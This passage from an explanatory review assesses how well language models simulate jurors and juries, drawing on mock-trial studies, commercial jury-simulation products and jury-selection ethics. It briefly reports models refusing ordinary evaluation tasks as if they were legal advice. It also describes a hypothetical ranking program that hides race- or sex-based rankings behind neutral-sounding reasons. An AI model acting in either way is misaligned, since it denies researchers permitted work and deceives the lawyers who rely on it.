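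These gaps are small, with Cohen's *d* between 0.10 and 0.25. They are statistically significant partly because Patel and colleagues drew thousands of simulated respondents from the answers of about 250 people. The human groups differed significantly from each other in only three comparisons, on lawyers' fees, permit prices and interest rates. On lawyers' fees, every family of models was closer to people with degrees, who gave higher figures. The results are a good reason to check a model against different groups, but they don't show that it would mispredict a jury with few graduates on most of these questions.

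### A dictionary for judges

Arbel proposes that judges consult models about reasonableness as they consult dictionaries about the meaning of words. His main example is *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a case about a television advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim in 1999 because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Under Arbel's proposal, a judge could first ask models to answer as the teenagers Pepsi was trying to reach. If many of the simulated teenagers took the offer seriously, the judge could still dismiss the claim but would have reason to suspect that someone could reasonably disagree.

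One objection is that many legal questions are about what people should do, which no survey can settle. Arbel agrees that a model should never decide a case. He thinks it is most useful when the legal question is about what people believe, such as whether a label would mislead consumers, and least useful for applying the Hand formula or a constitutional right. Even in those last cases, he argues, it could make judges more candid, because a judge who knows that most people disagree can still rule against them but has to defend the ruling as a policy choice instead of presenting it as common sense.

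A judge or lawyer could also try different models and prompts until one gave the desired answer. Arbel proposes that courts disclose the model, prompt and personas and let both sides suggest alternatives, perhaps under the federal rule on court-appointed experts. This would expose the problem but not solve it, because each side could bring a different model, and Arbel's own tests give a judge little basis for choosing between them.

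Models' answers are also biased towards majority opinion, and their training data can be out of date. Arbel recommends testing personas from minority groups, consulting real members of those groups when the stakes are high, and avoiding models where attitudes are changing fast. The bias is a particular problem in the Pepsi case, where the question is whether *no* reasonable person could take the offer seriously. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time could miss the minority who might. Arbel says models are better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters. Yet he imagines a judge citing a model's estimate that 68% of teenagers would see an offer, and his experiments did not test whether models can predict such percentages.

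Arbel's best reply to these objections is that the alternative is often a judge's unaided guess. He gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission, which reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020 with the help of a consumer survey about 25 years old. Surveys can be expensive, but short ones need not be. At the rates Patel and colleagues report, they paid their 500 participants about $700 in total, before any recruitment platform fees. For a question that adults can answer in a few minutes, a court or agency could afford to ask real people and use the model only to prepare the questions. Teenagers are harder to recruit, which makes a model more tempting in a case like Pepsi's but also makes its predictions harder to check. The youngest participant in Jaeger's experiments was 20.

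## Simulated jurors and their verdicts

A juror in a criminal trial has to judge how likely it is that the defendant did what the prosecution alleges, and then decide whether that is likely enough to convict. Researchers have given language models the materials from mock trials and prompted them to answer as simulated jurors. They found that models can come close to people's estimates of how likely the allegation is to be true and still give very different verdicts from people.

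### A sexual-assault trial in 24 versions

In 2023 Fraser and colleagues published a mock-jury experiment about an alleged sexual assault reported years later. According to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, 752 university students each read one version of an eight-page transcript containing opening and closing statements, testimony and jury instructions. The versions varied the defendant's race (Black or white), the defendant's job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years).

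Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave all 24 versions to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read each version 32 times in separate sessions, which produced 2,304 responses. Each time, it rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict. The models' average probability was higher than the students' (63.56 against 58.82), but the models convicted in only 21% of sessions, while 49% of the students convicted.

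### How a higher probability can produce fewer convictions

The models can rate guilt as more probable than the students do and still convict less often, if they require a higher probability before they convict. Suppose ten students rate the probability of guilt at 20, 30, 40, 45, 55, 65, 75, 80, 85 and 95 percent, and convict if their rating is above 60. Their average is 59, and five of them convict. Suppose ten runs of a model give 55, 58, 60, 62, 63, 64, 65, 67, 72 and 74 percent, and the model convicts only above 70. Its average is 64, but it convicts only twice.

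The narrow spread of the model's ratings also affects how many runs convict. If the students in this example also required a rating above 70, four of them would convict, compared with two of the model's runs, because more of the students' ratings are far above the average. In the real data, the students' ratings of a single version had a standard deviation between 22 and 32. The models' ratings varied less even across all 24 versions together, with standard deviations of 2.7 for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1-preview.

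But low spread can't be the whole explanation. About half of the students convicted, so their cut-off was probably near the middle of their ratings, at about 60. Most of the models' ratings were above 60, so with the same cut-off the models would have convicted more often than the students. If the models' ratings roughly followed a normal distribution, their conviction rate of 21% implies a cut-off of about 71.

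A second experiment by the same research group supports this explanation. In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2020 study by Garrett and others. In the case used, someone fires a gun during an attempted robbery, police later find a gun in the defendant's car, and an expert compares it with a bullet from the scene. GPT-4o convicted in 9.4% of its 5,600 responses, compared with 50.4% of people. The table shows the results for five ways of wording the expert's conclusion.

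| Expert's conclusion | Chance that the defendant fired (people) | Chance (GPT-4o) | Guilty verdicts (people) | Guilty verdicts (GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconclusive | 38% | 40% | 21% | 0% |
| The gun cannot be excluded | 59% | 51% | 39% | 0.3% |
| The bullet came from the gun | 69% | 62% | 61% | 12% |
| It came from the gun, "more likely than not" | 70% | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| It came from the gun, to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 68% | 61% | 55% | 19% |

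When the expert said simply that the bullet came from the gun, GPT-4o put the chance of guilt at 62% and convicted in 12% of its runs. People who heard only that the gun could not be excluded put the chance at 59%, but 39% of them convicted. The comparison is imperfect because in half of its runs GPT-4o had first read a scientific report critical of firearm analysis, which made it more cautious. But the report can't explain the whole gap. Even if every conviction had come from the runs without the report, GPT-4o would have convicted less often in those runs than people did.

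GPT-4o's acquittal may have been legally correct. The bullet was almost the only evidence, and a 62% chance is hard to call proof beyond reasonable doubt. Sun and colleagues also report that some models' explanations distinguished a not-guilty verdict from a finding of innocence. A model that applies the judge's instruction more strictly than jurors do will underestimate how often jurors convict.

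Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the probability of guilt at about 62 in nearly every session, and the researchers' regressions imply that it almost never convicted. A cut-off of 71 would explain this, but a simpler explanation fits equally well: the model may avoid the word "guilty" whatever the evidence. A user can test this by adding a confession and clear video footage to the case. If the model's rating rises to 95 and it still acquits, the cut-off doesn't explain its verdict.

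Someone who needs to predict a conviction rate should therefore ask the model for the probability as well as the verdict. If they have human verdicts from several similar cases, they can find the cut-off at which the model's ratings reproduce those verdicts, then test it on a case not used to choose it. This method doesn't work for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ratings were almost the same for every version of the trial.

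### Race, occupation, accusers and delay

Sun and colleagues report the effect of each detail as an odds ratio. The percentages below are the conviction rates that those ratios imply, given that the models convicted in 21% of sessions overall.

| Detail | Models' convictions | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 25% of white defendants, 17% of Black defendants | Convicted white defendants more often |
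| Occupation | 23% of dentists, 19% of landscapers | No robust effect |
| Accusers | 39% with five, 3% with one | Convicted more often with five |
| Delay | 25% after 5 years, 21% after 20, 17% after 35 | No robust effect |

The number of accusers had by far the largest effect. Sun and colleagues write that five accusers made a conviction 18.16 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the conviction rate rose about twelvefold. They regard this as a fallacy that the models share with people, since a pattern of accusations doesn't prove a particular assault. But independent accusations from five people are evidence, and the dispute is over whether a court should let the jury hear them. The 3% conviction rate with a single accuser is more worrying for a lawyer, because the models would predict almost certain acquittal in any similar case, whatever else the lawyer changed.

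Like the students, the models convicted white defendants more often. In a pilot study with GPT-4o and Claude, this effect was smaller than in the students. Claude's probability ratings in the main study showed no significant effect of race.

The models could most easily mislead a lawyer about the effect of delay. They convicted less often as the delay grew, but delay had no robust effect on the students' verdicts. A defence lawyer who relied on the models would therefore spend time on the 35-year delay, which may do little to persuade a jury.

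Sun and colleagues also gave the models two versions of the case side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. The o1-preview model always chose the landscaper over the dentist, although the models had rated dentists slightly more likely to be guilty when they read one version at a time. GPT-4o chose each about equally often, and Claude mostly refused to choose. The separate ratings are the better guide because a juror sees only one defendant.

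### Asking a model why it convicted

To find out why these details mattered, Sun and colleagues asked the model nine more questions in each session of the main study. It gave ratings from 1 to 7 on matters such as how credible the accuser was, how strong her memory was likely to be, and whether the defendant was a typical sex offender. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. For example, shorter delays were associated with higher ratings of the accuser's memory, which were associated with higher probabilities of guilt.

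The analysis can't establish that a belief about memory caused the verdict. The model answered the nine questions before judging guilt, so its answers were part of the input for the verdict. A model that has just rated the accuser as highly credible is likely to give a consistent answer about guilt, even if credibility would otherwise have played no part. Most of the ratings also rose and fell with the probability of guilt, so almost any of them could look like a cause. The questions probably didn't create the main results, though, because the pilot study left them out and found a similar gap between the average probability of guilt (63.30) and the share of sessions ending in conviction (26%).

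Some of the questions make little sense for a model. People sometimes judge a wrongdoer from their own group more harshly than one from outside it, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Sun and colleagues tested for it by asking each model how ashamed it felt of the accused. The shame ratings partly accounted for the harsher treatment of white defendants. But a language model has no race, so its answer may only reflect how bad the alleged behaviour was. Sun and colleagues also say the question may not measure the effect well.

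The answers about traumatic memory are a good reason not to treat a model's stated beliefs as the reasons for its judgments. The more strongly a model agreed that trauma strengthens memory, the more a long delay lowered the probability of guilt it gave, although someone with that belief should worry less about a long delay. Each increase in the delay, from 5 to 20 years or from 20 to 35, lowered the probability by about 0.6 points in sessions where the model's agreement was low and by 2.4 points where it was high.

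A better test would vary how much the case depends on the accuser's memory, without asking the model about memory. The researcher could add to one version of the transcript a diary entry that the accuser wrote on the night of the assault. If doubts about her memory explain the effect of delay, the effect should be smaller in that version.

### Confessions with the name removed

American courts often have to guess how jurors will interpret a confession. Suppose George and William are on trial together for robbery, and George has told the police that he and William did it. If George doesn't testify, William's lawyer can't question George, and using the statement against William may violate his constitutional right to confront witnesses. Prosecutors therefore sometimes replace William's name with a blank or with "the other person". This protects William only if jurors don't assume the statement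 refers to him.

Harrington and Stillwell tested models on this question in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (2026). The title comes from their first attempts, when they asked models from 2024 to invent realistic jurors. One juror was a 102-year-old who worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*. The models also often refused to judge the evidence because they treated the task as a request for legal advice.

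For the main test, the researchers recruited 1,198 Americans eligible for jury service. Each read the case with one of four confessions and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. Two of the confessions hid his name, one with a blank and one with "the other person". The third named him, and the fourth incriminated him only by inference. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, then rated the same confessions once for each participant, using a persona with that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

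| Respondent | Average size of miss | Average rating compared with people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | 0.04 lower |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 0.81 higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 2.34 lower |

Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that even GPT-4.1 was less precise than real jurors. But 2.03 is the average distance between people's ratings and their group's average, and a model would need that average in advance to do as well. A fairer human benchmark is the average gap between two randomly chosen people's ratings. If ratings follow a normal distribution, this gap is 1.41 times 2.03, or about 2.9 points. By this standard, GPT-4.1 predicted individuals somewhat better than another juror would, Gemini about as well, and Claude worse.

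A more serious problem is that Claude's error depended on the wording, so adding 2.34 points to all of its ratings wouldn't correct it. The article's breakdown by education implies that people gave the two confessions with a hidden name an average of about 6.3, while Claude gave them about 1.9. For the other two confessions, people averaged about 5.9 and Claude about 5.4. Unlike people, Claude rated the confessions as if hiding the name removed most of their force. A prosecutor relying on Claude would wrongly think that blanking out the name had solved the problem.

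Claude's explanations suggest where the error came from. In one, it wrote that George's statement didn't name William and so was no evidence against him. A judge might tell jurors to reason like this, but people apparently noticed that only two men were on trial. GPT-4.1 drew the same inference as people, writing that William, as the only co-defendant, was probably the accomplice.

### Why the models may have failed

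Harrington and Stillwell suggest three causes, which they present as likely rather than proven. The first is that each model has its own style of reasoning. Claude's explanations were cautious and often mentioned the need for corroboration, whereas Gemini's were assertive, and the models' average errors match these styles. But the people in the study gave no explanations, and nobody can tell from a model's explanation whether it led to the rating or only justified it.

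Harrington and Stillwell's second suggestion is that the models treated demographic details as scripts, substituting identity for reasoning. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 for all 46 Black participants, all 33 whose education ended with a high school diploma and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 mostly ignored the personas and gave a 9 for nearly everyone who read that confession, since so many unrelated traits are unlikely to all lead to exactly the same score.

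Claude's answers support the same conclusion. In six explanations it cited the persona's education, with phrases such as "as someone with higher education", and each time gave a rating of 2. But it gave ratings of about 2 at every level of education when the confession hid William's name, so mentioning education made the answers sound individual without changing the ratings.

The third suggestion is that hidden instructions from the developers made the models too cautious or too confident. The evidence is leaked instructions for the companies' chat products, and Claude's included many warnings about harm. But programs that send requests to a model directly usually don't receive those instructions, so the instructions may not have affected much of the study. Training on human feedback is a more plausible source of caution, because it affects the model however someone uses it.

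The researchers then trained a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, on their participants' answers and report that its ratings came much closer to people's. They had not yet set aside any participants for testing, so the improvement may only show that the model learned the answers it was trained on. They also used the average or most common human answer to each question, which would teach a model to predict the typical juror but not how much jurors disagree.

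### Commercial simulated jurors

Companies already sell simulated jurors to trial lawyers. In 2025, Schweitzer and Salerno compared several of these products with people's decisions in two cases. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes their conclusion that the predictions differed widely from human decisions and that "they differ among each other and even within themselves." The same product could therefore give a lawyer different answers about the same case. The quotation doesn't include the size of the errors, and two cases are too few to rank the products.

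The post also argues that such products should fail because a model learns from existing text. For most cases, nobody has written about how jurors will react, so the post concludes that the model can only guess from other cases. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 should have failed to predict survey experiments that were unpublished when its training ended. It predicted the results of many of them, so guessing from other cases can work. The jury consultants the post recommends instead also guess from other cases, though from ones they have watched themselves.

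### Five hundred invented trials

The largest test so far, Wu's (2026) *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, uses newer models. It introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 disputed criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. In one, a woman stabs her partner during a fight and claims he had threatened her for weeks. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a stereotype and one who contradicts it. Each defendant either makes a statement of about 15 sentences or says nothing.

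Twenty models judged every version as each of 12 simulated jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative (−5) to strongly liberal (+5). The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Wu reports 432,000 decisions in total, although 500 cases with 960 decisions each would make 480,000. The jurors chose a charge or acquitted, and a legal expert scored the severity of each possible verdict from 0 to 15.

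For most models, the verdict was the same with and without the defendant's statement in 70% to 80% of the comparisons. When it changed, it often became harsher, and some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Fifteen of the 20 models gave more severe verdicts on average after a statement, but the changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

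Wu likens the unchanged verdicts to real jurors who make up their minds early and don't change them. The models can't have done this, because they judged each case with and without the statement in separate prompts, so no simulated juror formed an opinion before reading the defendant's statement. The verdicts could have stayed the same because the evidence outweighed the statement, or because the model gave the statement little attention. Chance may also account for some of the changes, since a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. A user can measure this by running every prompt twice before attributing any change to the statement.

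Conservative jurors gave the harshest verdicts and liberal jurors the most lenient, with neutral jurors in between. Jurors were also more lenient toward defendants whose background was likely to appeal to people with their politics. In most of the models, this match between background and politics predicted the statement's effect better than its emotional force or remorse did.

However, much of this pattern was built into the materials. GPT-5.4 wrote each juror's profile to include a likely perspective on jury service. One liberal juror, for example, was described as likely to emphasise defendants' rights. GPT-5.4 also wrote the defendants' backgrounds to appeal to one side or the other. The verdict prompt then told the model that its background might affect its decision. A model that follows instructions well should therefore produce political differences, whether or not real jurors in the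 same case would show them.

### The verdicts JuryBench collected from people

In JuryBench's human comparison, twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the more ordinary cases, read the defendant's statement in each, and judged the cases again. The table compares these participants with the models that differed most in how often their verdicts changed on the same cases.

| Respondents | Unchanged | More lenient | Harsher | Average change in severity |
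| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve people | 70% | 13% | 17% | 0.29 harsher |
| Grok 4.3 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 0.31 harsher |
| GPT-4o Mini | 89% | 4% | 7% | 0.17 harsher |

Most models were closer to the 70% than GPT-4o Mini was, but the human and model figures measure different things. The people had already given a verdict when they saw the statement, and some may have kept that verdict to be consistent. A study closer to the models' task would give the statement to one group of people and withhold it from another.

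The human answers also don't test the findings about politics and background. Nearly all of the participants described themselves as close to neutral, so Wu could not compare conservatives with liberals. Wu also dropped the match between juror and defendant from the analysis, partly because people easily overlooked the defendant's background in a written survey. Wu explains that the models process the description as if the defendant were a real person. But the models and the participants both had only text, and the background affected the models' answers even though people tended to miss it. This suggests that the models overestimate how much a defendant's background affects people who read about a case. It doesn't show whether they also overestimate its effect on jurors who watch the defendant for days.

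The models also differed from people in how they responded to remorse. The 12 people tended to give more lenient verdicts when statements were more emotional, but harsher ones when statements were more remorseful. Many of the models were also more lenient towards more emotional statements, but only Grok 4.3 and a few GPT models were clearly harsher towards more remorseful ones. Remorse made no clear difference to about half of the models and made several others more lenient. A defence lawyer who used one of the models that remorse made more lenient to polish an apology might end up with a harsher verdict, although 12 people are too few to settle how jurors react to remorse.

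### What agreement with published findings can show

Wu also supports the simulation by noting that its results agree with earlier research, in which conservative jurors were more inclined to convict and jurors were more lenient toward people like themselves. Sun and colleagues found racial bias in the same direction as that of the students in Fraser and colleagues' study. Such matches show that a model can produce a known pattern, but not that the pattern is the right size or would appear in the case a lawyer is preparing.

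A match with published research is also weak evidence when the findings conflict. Some studies find that a defendant's statement earns sympathy and others find that it backfires, so a model would agree with some published work whichever way its verdicts moved. Similarity between juror and defendant raises the same problem, because most studies find that it leads to leniency while the black sheep effect predicts harsher treatment. The models may also have been trained on the studies. Fraser and colleagues' experiment appeared in 2023, before the models that Sun and colleagues tested were released.

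Disagreement between a model and human jurors is more informative than agreement. If a model fails to reproduce a large, well-established effect, a user has good reason not to rely on it for related questions. Agreement would be equally informative only if the researcher recorded a numerical prediction from the model before collecting people's verdicts on a new case. A prediction that the conviction rate will fall from 60% to 45% if the defendant apologises can be wrong about the size of the effect, not only about whether remorse matters.

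### Signs of an unreliable verdict

A user without human verdicts for comparison can still catch many bad simulations by looking at the answers and running a few extra prompts. Any of the following is a reason to distrust the result.

- The model puts the chance of guilt at 60 or 70 but almost never convicts. Its verdicts then reflect its cut-off, and a lawyer would be wrong to read them as confidence in the defence.
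- Twenty runs all give the same verdict in a case that lawyers think could go either way. If half of the public would convict, 20 randomly chosen people would all agree about once in 500,000 tries.
- The verdict changes when the user only reorders the witnesses or rephrases the question, or stays the same when the user removes the main evidence.
- The explanation uses a legal distinction that jurors may ignore, such as whether a confession names the defendant.
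- Simulated jurors mention their persona ("as a mother", "as someone with higher education") in their reasons, but swapping the personas leaves the verdicts as they were. If swapping them reverses nearly every verdict, the model is probably acting out the description.
- Two models disagree about whether a fact helps or hurts the defendant, as they did about the defendants' statements in JuryBench.
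- The seller of a simulation reports its accuracy only on the people whose answers it used for training.

Real verdicts also follow group deliberation, which none of these tests simulated, so even a good prediction of individual votes may not predict the jury's decision. Someone whose decision depends on the conviction rate could have 50 mock jurors read the same summary, which would estimate the rate to within about 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it would have been enough to reveal the gap between GPT-4o's 9% and people's 50% in the firearm case.

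## Simulated juries in trial preparation and in court

Before an important trial, lawyers often try out their case on people who resemble the likely jurors. In *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials*, Lat compares this to testing a product before launch. Jury consultants survey the community, run focus groups, stage mock trials and help choose jurors. Mock juries cost between a few thousand dollars and about $60,000 each, according to industry estimates that Arbel collected, so mainly wealthy clients use them.

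Some firms now recruit much larger samples online. According to Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers hire as many as 1,200 mock jurors at less than $60 each. They present about an hour of argument to one group, then try different versions on other groups until they find the strongest. *JuryBall*, a 2024 book by three trial lawyers who promote this method, describes a child sexual-abuse case in New Mexico with a settlement offer of $15 million. The mock juries' responses suggested that even a poor result at trial would bring at least $77 million. The offer was refused, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The lawyers chose which cases to include in their book, so this one may not be typical.

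### Products that simulate jurors

Vendors now sell simulated jurors for the same work. *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) describes a demonstration at a seminar for defence lawyers in Nashville. Lawyers presented an invented case about a woman who hurt her ankle on a bar's mechanical bull and later broke her leg when a drunk customer of the bar hit her vehicle. Software from Viewpoints.ai, the company Yeykelis runs, gave the same materials to 100 simulated jurors while a mock jury of local people deliberated.

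The people split 7–4 for the bar and would have awarded a little over $50,000 if they had to award something. The simulation predicted a 7–5 split for the bar and an award of $200,000. Reeves and Yeykelis conclude that the two generally agreed, even though the simulation took a hundredth of the time and cost a tenth as much.

One near-even split is weak evidence of accuracy. If twelve simulated jurors had each flipped a coin, they would have split 7–5 for the bar 19% of the time. The awards also differed by a factor of four. The software drew 10,000 juries from its pool and found that 23% of them matched the human result most closely. This is not further evidence of accuracy, because random draws from any pool in which seven in twelve jurors favour the defence will produce a 7–5 split about 23% of the time.

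Other products give feedback on a lawyer's performance. When Insurance Journal tried JuryVision, an app that assesses opening arguments, the feedback covered delivery and appearance as much as substance. JuryLab analyses people's facial expressions as they watch trial videos. Harrington and Stillwell write that nobody has benchmarked JuryLab against representative data on jurors or validated it with measures of accuracy.

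It is hard to tell how many trial teams use simulated jurors in real cases. *Designing Persuasion* (Yoon, 2026) describes a team showing three alternative opening statements to dozens of simulated jurors, and Wu writes that some lawyers have started to run mock trials on models, but neither names a case. The start-up Courtroom claims that some of the 100 largest US law firms use its simulations (Pulse 2.0, *Courtroom Emerges From Stealth With Pre-Seed Funding*).

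The jury consultant who wrote the Holland & Hart post doubts that such products can predict a jury's reaction, but accepts that they could help generate ideas. That use is safer because a lawyer can judge an idea without knowing how accurate the model is. In Nashville, the human jurors wanted to see the bar's surveillance video and asked whether the driver of the other vehicle had really been drunk. A simulation that produced the same questions would have been useful even if it predicted the wrong vote. Reeves and Yeykelis don't report whether their simulation produced them.

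### Why a jury is not an average juror

Most juries eventually reach the verdict that the majority favoured on the first ballot. Waters and Hans report in *A Jury of One* that only about 6% of criminal juries hang, or fail to agree. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who wrote the classic study of American juries, thought the first ballot was so decisive that deliberation mattered little. But jurors often discuss the case before they vote, so the first ballot may already reflect some persuasion.

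If the majority usually wins, a small error about individual jurors can become a large error about juries. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently votes guilty with probability $p$. The chance of seven or more guilty votes is

$$P = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k} p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

In the sexual-assault trial that Sun and colleagues gave to models, 49% of the students voted to convict, while the models did so in 21% of runs. The table shows how juries drawn from each group would split on the first ballot.

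| Chance that one juror votes guilty | Seven or more guilty | Eight or more guilty | Eight or more not guilty | Neither side has eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 36% | 18% | 21% | 61% |
| 21% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

The students were 2.3 times as likely as the models to convict, but juries of students would start with a majority for conviction about 70 times as often as juries of models.

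Even the 36% probably overstates how often the students' juries would convict. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) describes laboratory research in which juries usually reached the verdict that at least two thirds of jurors favored at the start, and generally acquitted or hung when there was no such majority. Only 18% of the students' juries would start with at least eight of twelve jurors voting guilty. A lawyer who sees that 49% of mock jurors convicted therefore shouldn't tell a client that the chance of conviction is 49%.

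Strong majorities sometimes lose too. The National Center for State Courts' *Hung Juries* reports real parallels to *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror talks eleven others into an acquittal. Juries acquitted in more than 12% of trials where a large majority at first favoured conviction, but convicted in only 3 of 71 trials where a large majority at first favoured acquittal.

The same arithmetic explains why some firms pay for very large mock juries. If 49% of 50 mock jurors convict, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 63%, and the chance of a guilty majority from 9% to 74%. With 1,200 mock jurors, the range for a guilty majority narrows to between 29% and 44%. Running a model 1,200 times would not narrow that range in the same way.

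### What dependence between jurors changes

These figures assume that jurors vote independently at a given conviction rate. Anything that sways all twelve jurors but is left out of the calculation breaks this assumption. For example, the models' 21% is an average over different versions of the trial. The models convicted in about 39% of sessions with five accusers and 3% of sessions with one. Juries would form a guilty majority 14% of the time in the five-accuser version and almost never in the one-accuser version. The average is 7%, compared with the 0.5% calculated by applying the 21% rate to every juror.

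In a real trial, a witness who testifies unusually well, or news coverage that the whole county has read, would similarly push jurors' votes in the same direction. If the votes were completely dependent, all twelve jurors would vote alike, and a jury would convict as often as a single juror does. Dependence therefore makes lopsided juries more common and reduces how much a jury magnifies an error in predicting individual votes. A lawyer should do the calculation separately for each version of the facts, and for the main witness testifying well and testifying badly.

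Dependence between models causes a different problem, because users may take agreement between several models as confirmation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given, so an error was a failure to predict the majority. If the errors of $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

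$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, three models would be worth 1.7, and adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. On the three datasets Kohli used, the models' figure was between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

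*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when ten models compared pairs of answers: together, the models were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors. None of these tasks was a trial, but a lawyer who gets the same verdict from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shouldn't count it as three independent opinions.

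### Model juries that deliberate

Researchers have also had simulated participants discuss a question before deciding. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed the discussions of 100 human groups that had tried to solve a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with the answer that one real person had given before the discussion, which prevented the model from solving the puzzle at the outset.

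Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in its chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. The model's familiarity with the puzzle doesn't explain this. When Shao replaced the usual letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the groups in reasoning mode still reached full agreement, and 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

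Much of this agreement did not depend on discussion. When Shao hid the other participants' messages, 91% of the reasoning groups still reached the same answer, compared with 31% of the chat groups. Twelve simulated jurors may therefore appear to persuade one another when they would have agreed anyway.

*DEBATE* (2025) found the same tendency in discussions of opinions, where no answer is correct. Disagreement between participants' private opinions fell by 0.11 points in human groups of four and by 0.33 in groups simulated with a small Llama model. Groups simulated with GPT-4o mini converged even more when the researchers removed each participant's initial opinion from its memory.

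The one experiment with a full jury of twelve had the opposite result. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave two older models the case from *Twelve Angry Men* and a persona for each juror in the film. In most runs, eleven jurors started with a guilty vote and one with a not-guilty vote. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, even when the prompt told them to keep an open mind. In runs with Llama 4 Scout, that instruction raised the number of changes from two to six.

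Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each set-up had only three runs. The film is also a poor benchmark, because a real jury that starts 11–1 for guilty usually convicts. The models were unrealistic because neither side gave way, whereas only about 6% of real criminal juries hang.

The prompts may explain why the jurors in this experiment rarely changed sides, while other simulated groups agreed easily. Each persona was given biases, emotional triggers and arguments to make, so a juror who changed sides would have had to break character. Since changing the instructions can apparently produce too much agreement or too little, a lifelike debate is not evidence that the verdict is realistic. For now, a lawyer would do better to use the model to estimate individual votes, and data from real juries to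 judge how first ballots become verdicts.

### Choosing jurors with software

Lawyers also use software to decide which real jurors to remove. US courts allow two kinds of challenge, as NAAG's *The Evolving Debate Over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges* (2020) explains. A challenge for cause removes someone who has shown they can't be fair. A peremptory challenge normally needs no reason, but each side gets a limited number.

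Nick Kosiavelon, an insurance lawyer in Massachusetts, told Insurance Journal that opposing lawyers from Morgan & Morgan seemed to have social media posts, property records and job details for each potential juror within an hour of seeing their names. The firm could not be reached for comment. The firm's client won less than 10% of what the lawyers had asked for. Kosiavelon thinks this was because the client was not very credible.

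The US Supreme Court banned peremptory challenges based on race in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) and on sex in *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994). Simulated jurors make it easy to break these rules. The Nashville software showed how the simulated jurors' race, gender, age and education affected their votes, and Reeves and Yeykelis suggest that lawyers could use this information in jury selection. A lawyer who struck jurors because of the results on race or gender would be acting illegally, even if those results were accurate.

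In Formal Opinion 517, issued in July 2025, the American Bar Association's ethics committee considered a hypothetical program that ranks jurors by race or sex without the lawyer's knowledge and supplies neutral-sounding reasons. A lawyer who relied on the rankings could violate *Batson* without meaning to discriminate. Doing so would also be professional misconduct if the lawyer knew, or reasonably should have known, that the challenges were unlawful. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, lawyers should do enough research to gain "a general understanding of the methodology" behind such a program.

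The opinion does not ban ranking software or discriminatory challenges that other law permits, and courts have allowed challenges based on age, marital status and economic circumstances. *Batson* applies nationwide, but Herman notes in *Steve Herman Examines ABA’s Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection* that only some states have adopted the conduct rule the opinion interprets.

A lawyer who understands generally how a program ranks jurors may still not be able to detect discrimination. A program that never receives a juror's race could rank people by neighbourhood, which is often closely related to race. The lawyer can test for direct discrimination by changing only the race or sex in a profile and checking whether the rank changes. Finding indirect discrimination also requires comparing the ranks of different groups across a jury pool. Ranking jurors this way may not help enough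 to justify the legal risk, since even "digital twins" built from people's answers to hundreds of questions predicted individuals poorly.

### Three AI jurors in North Carolina

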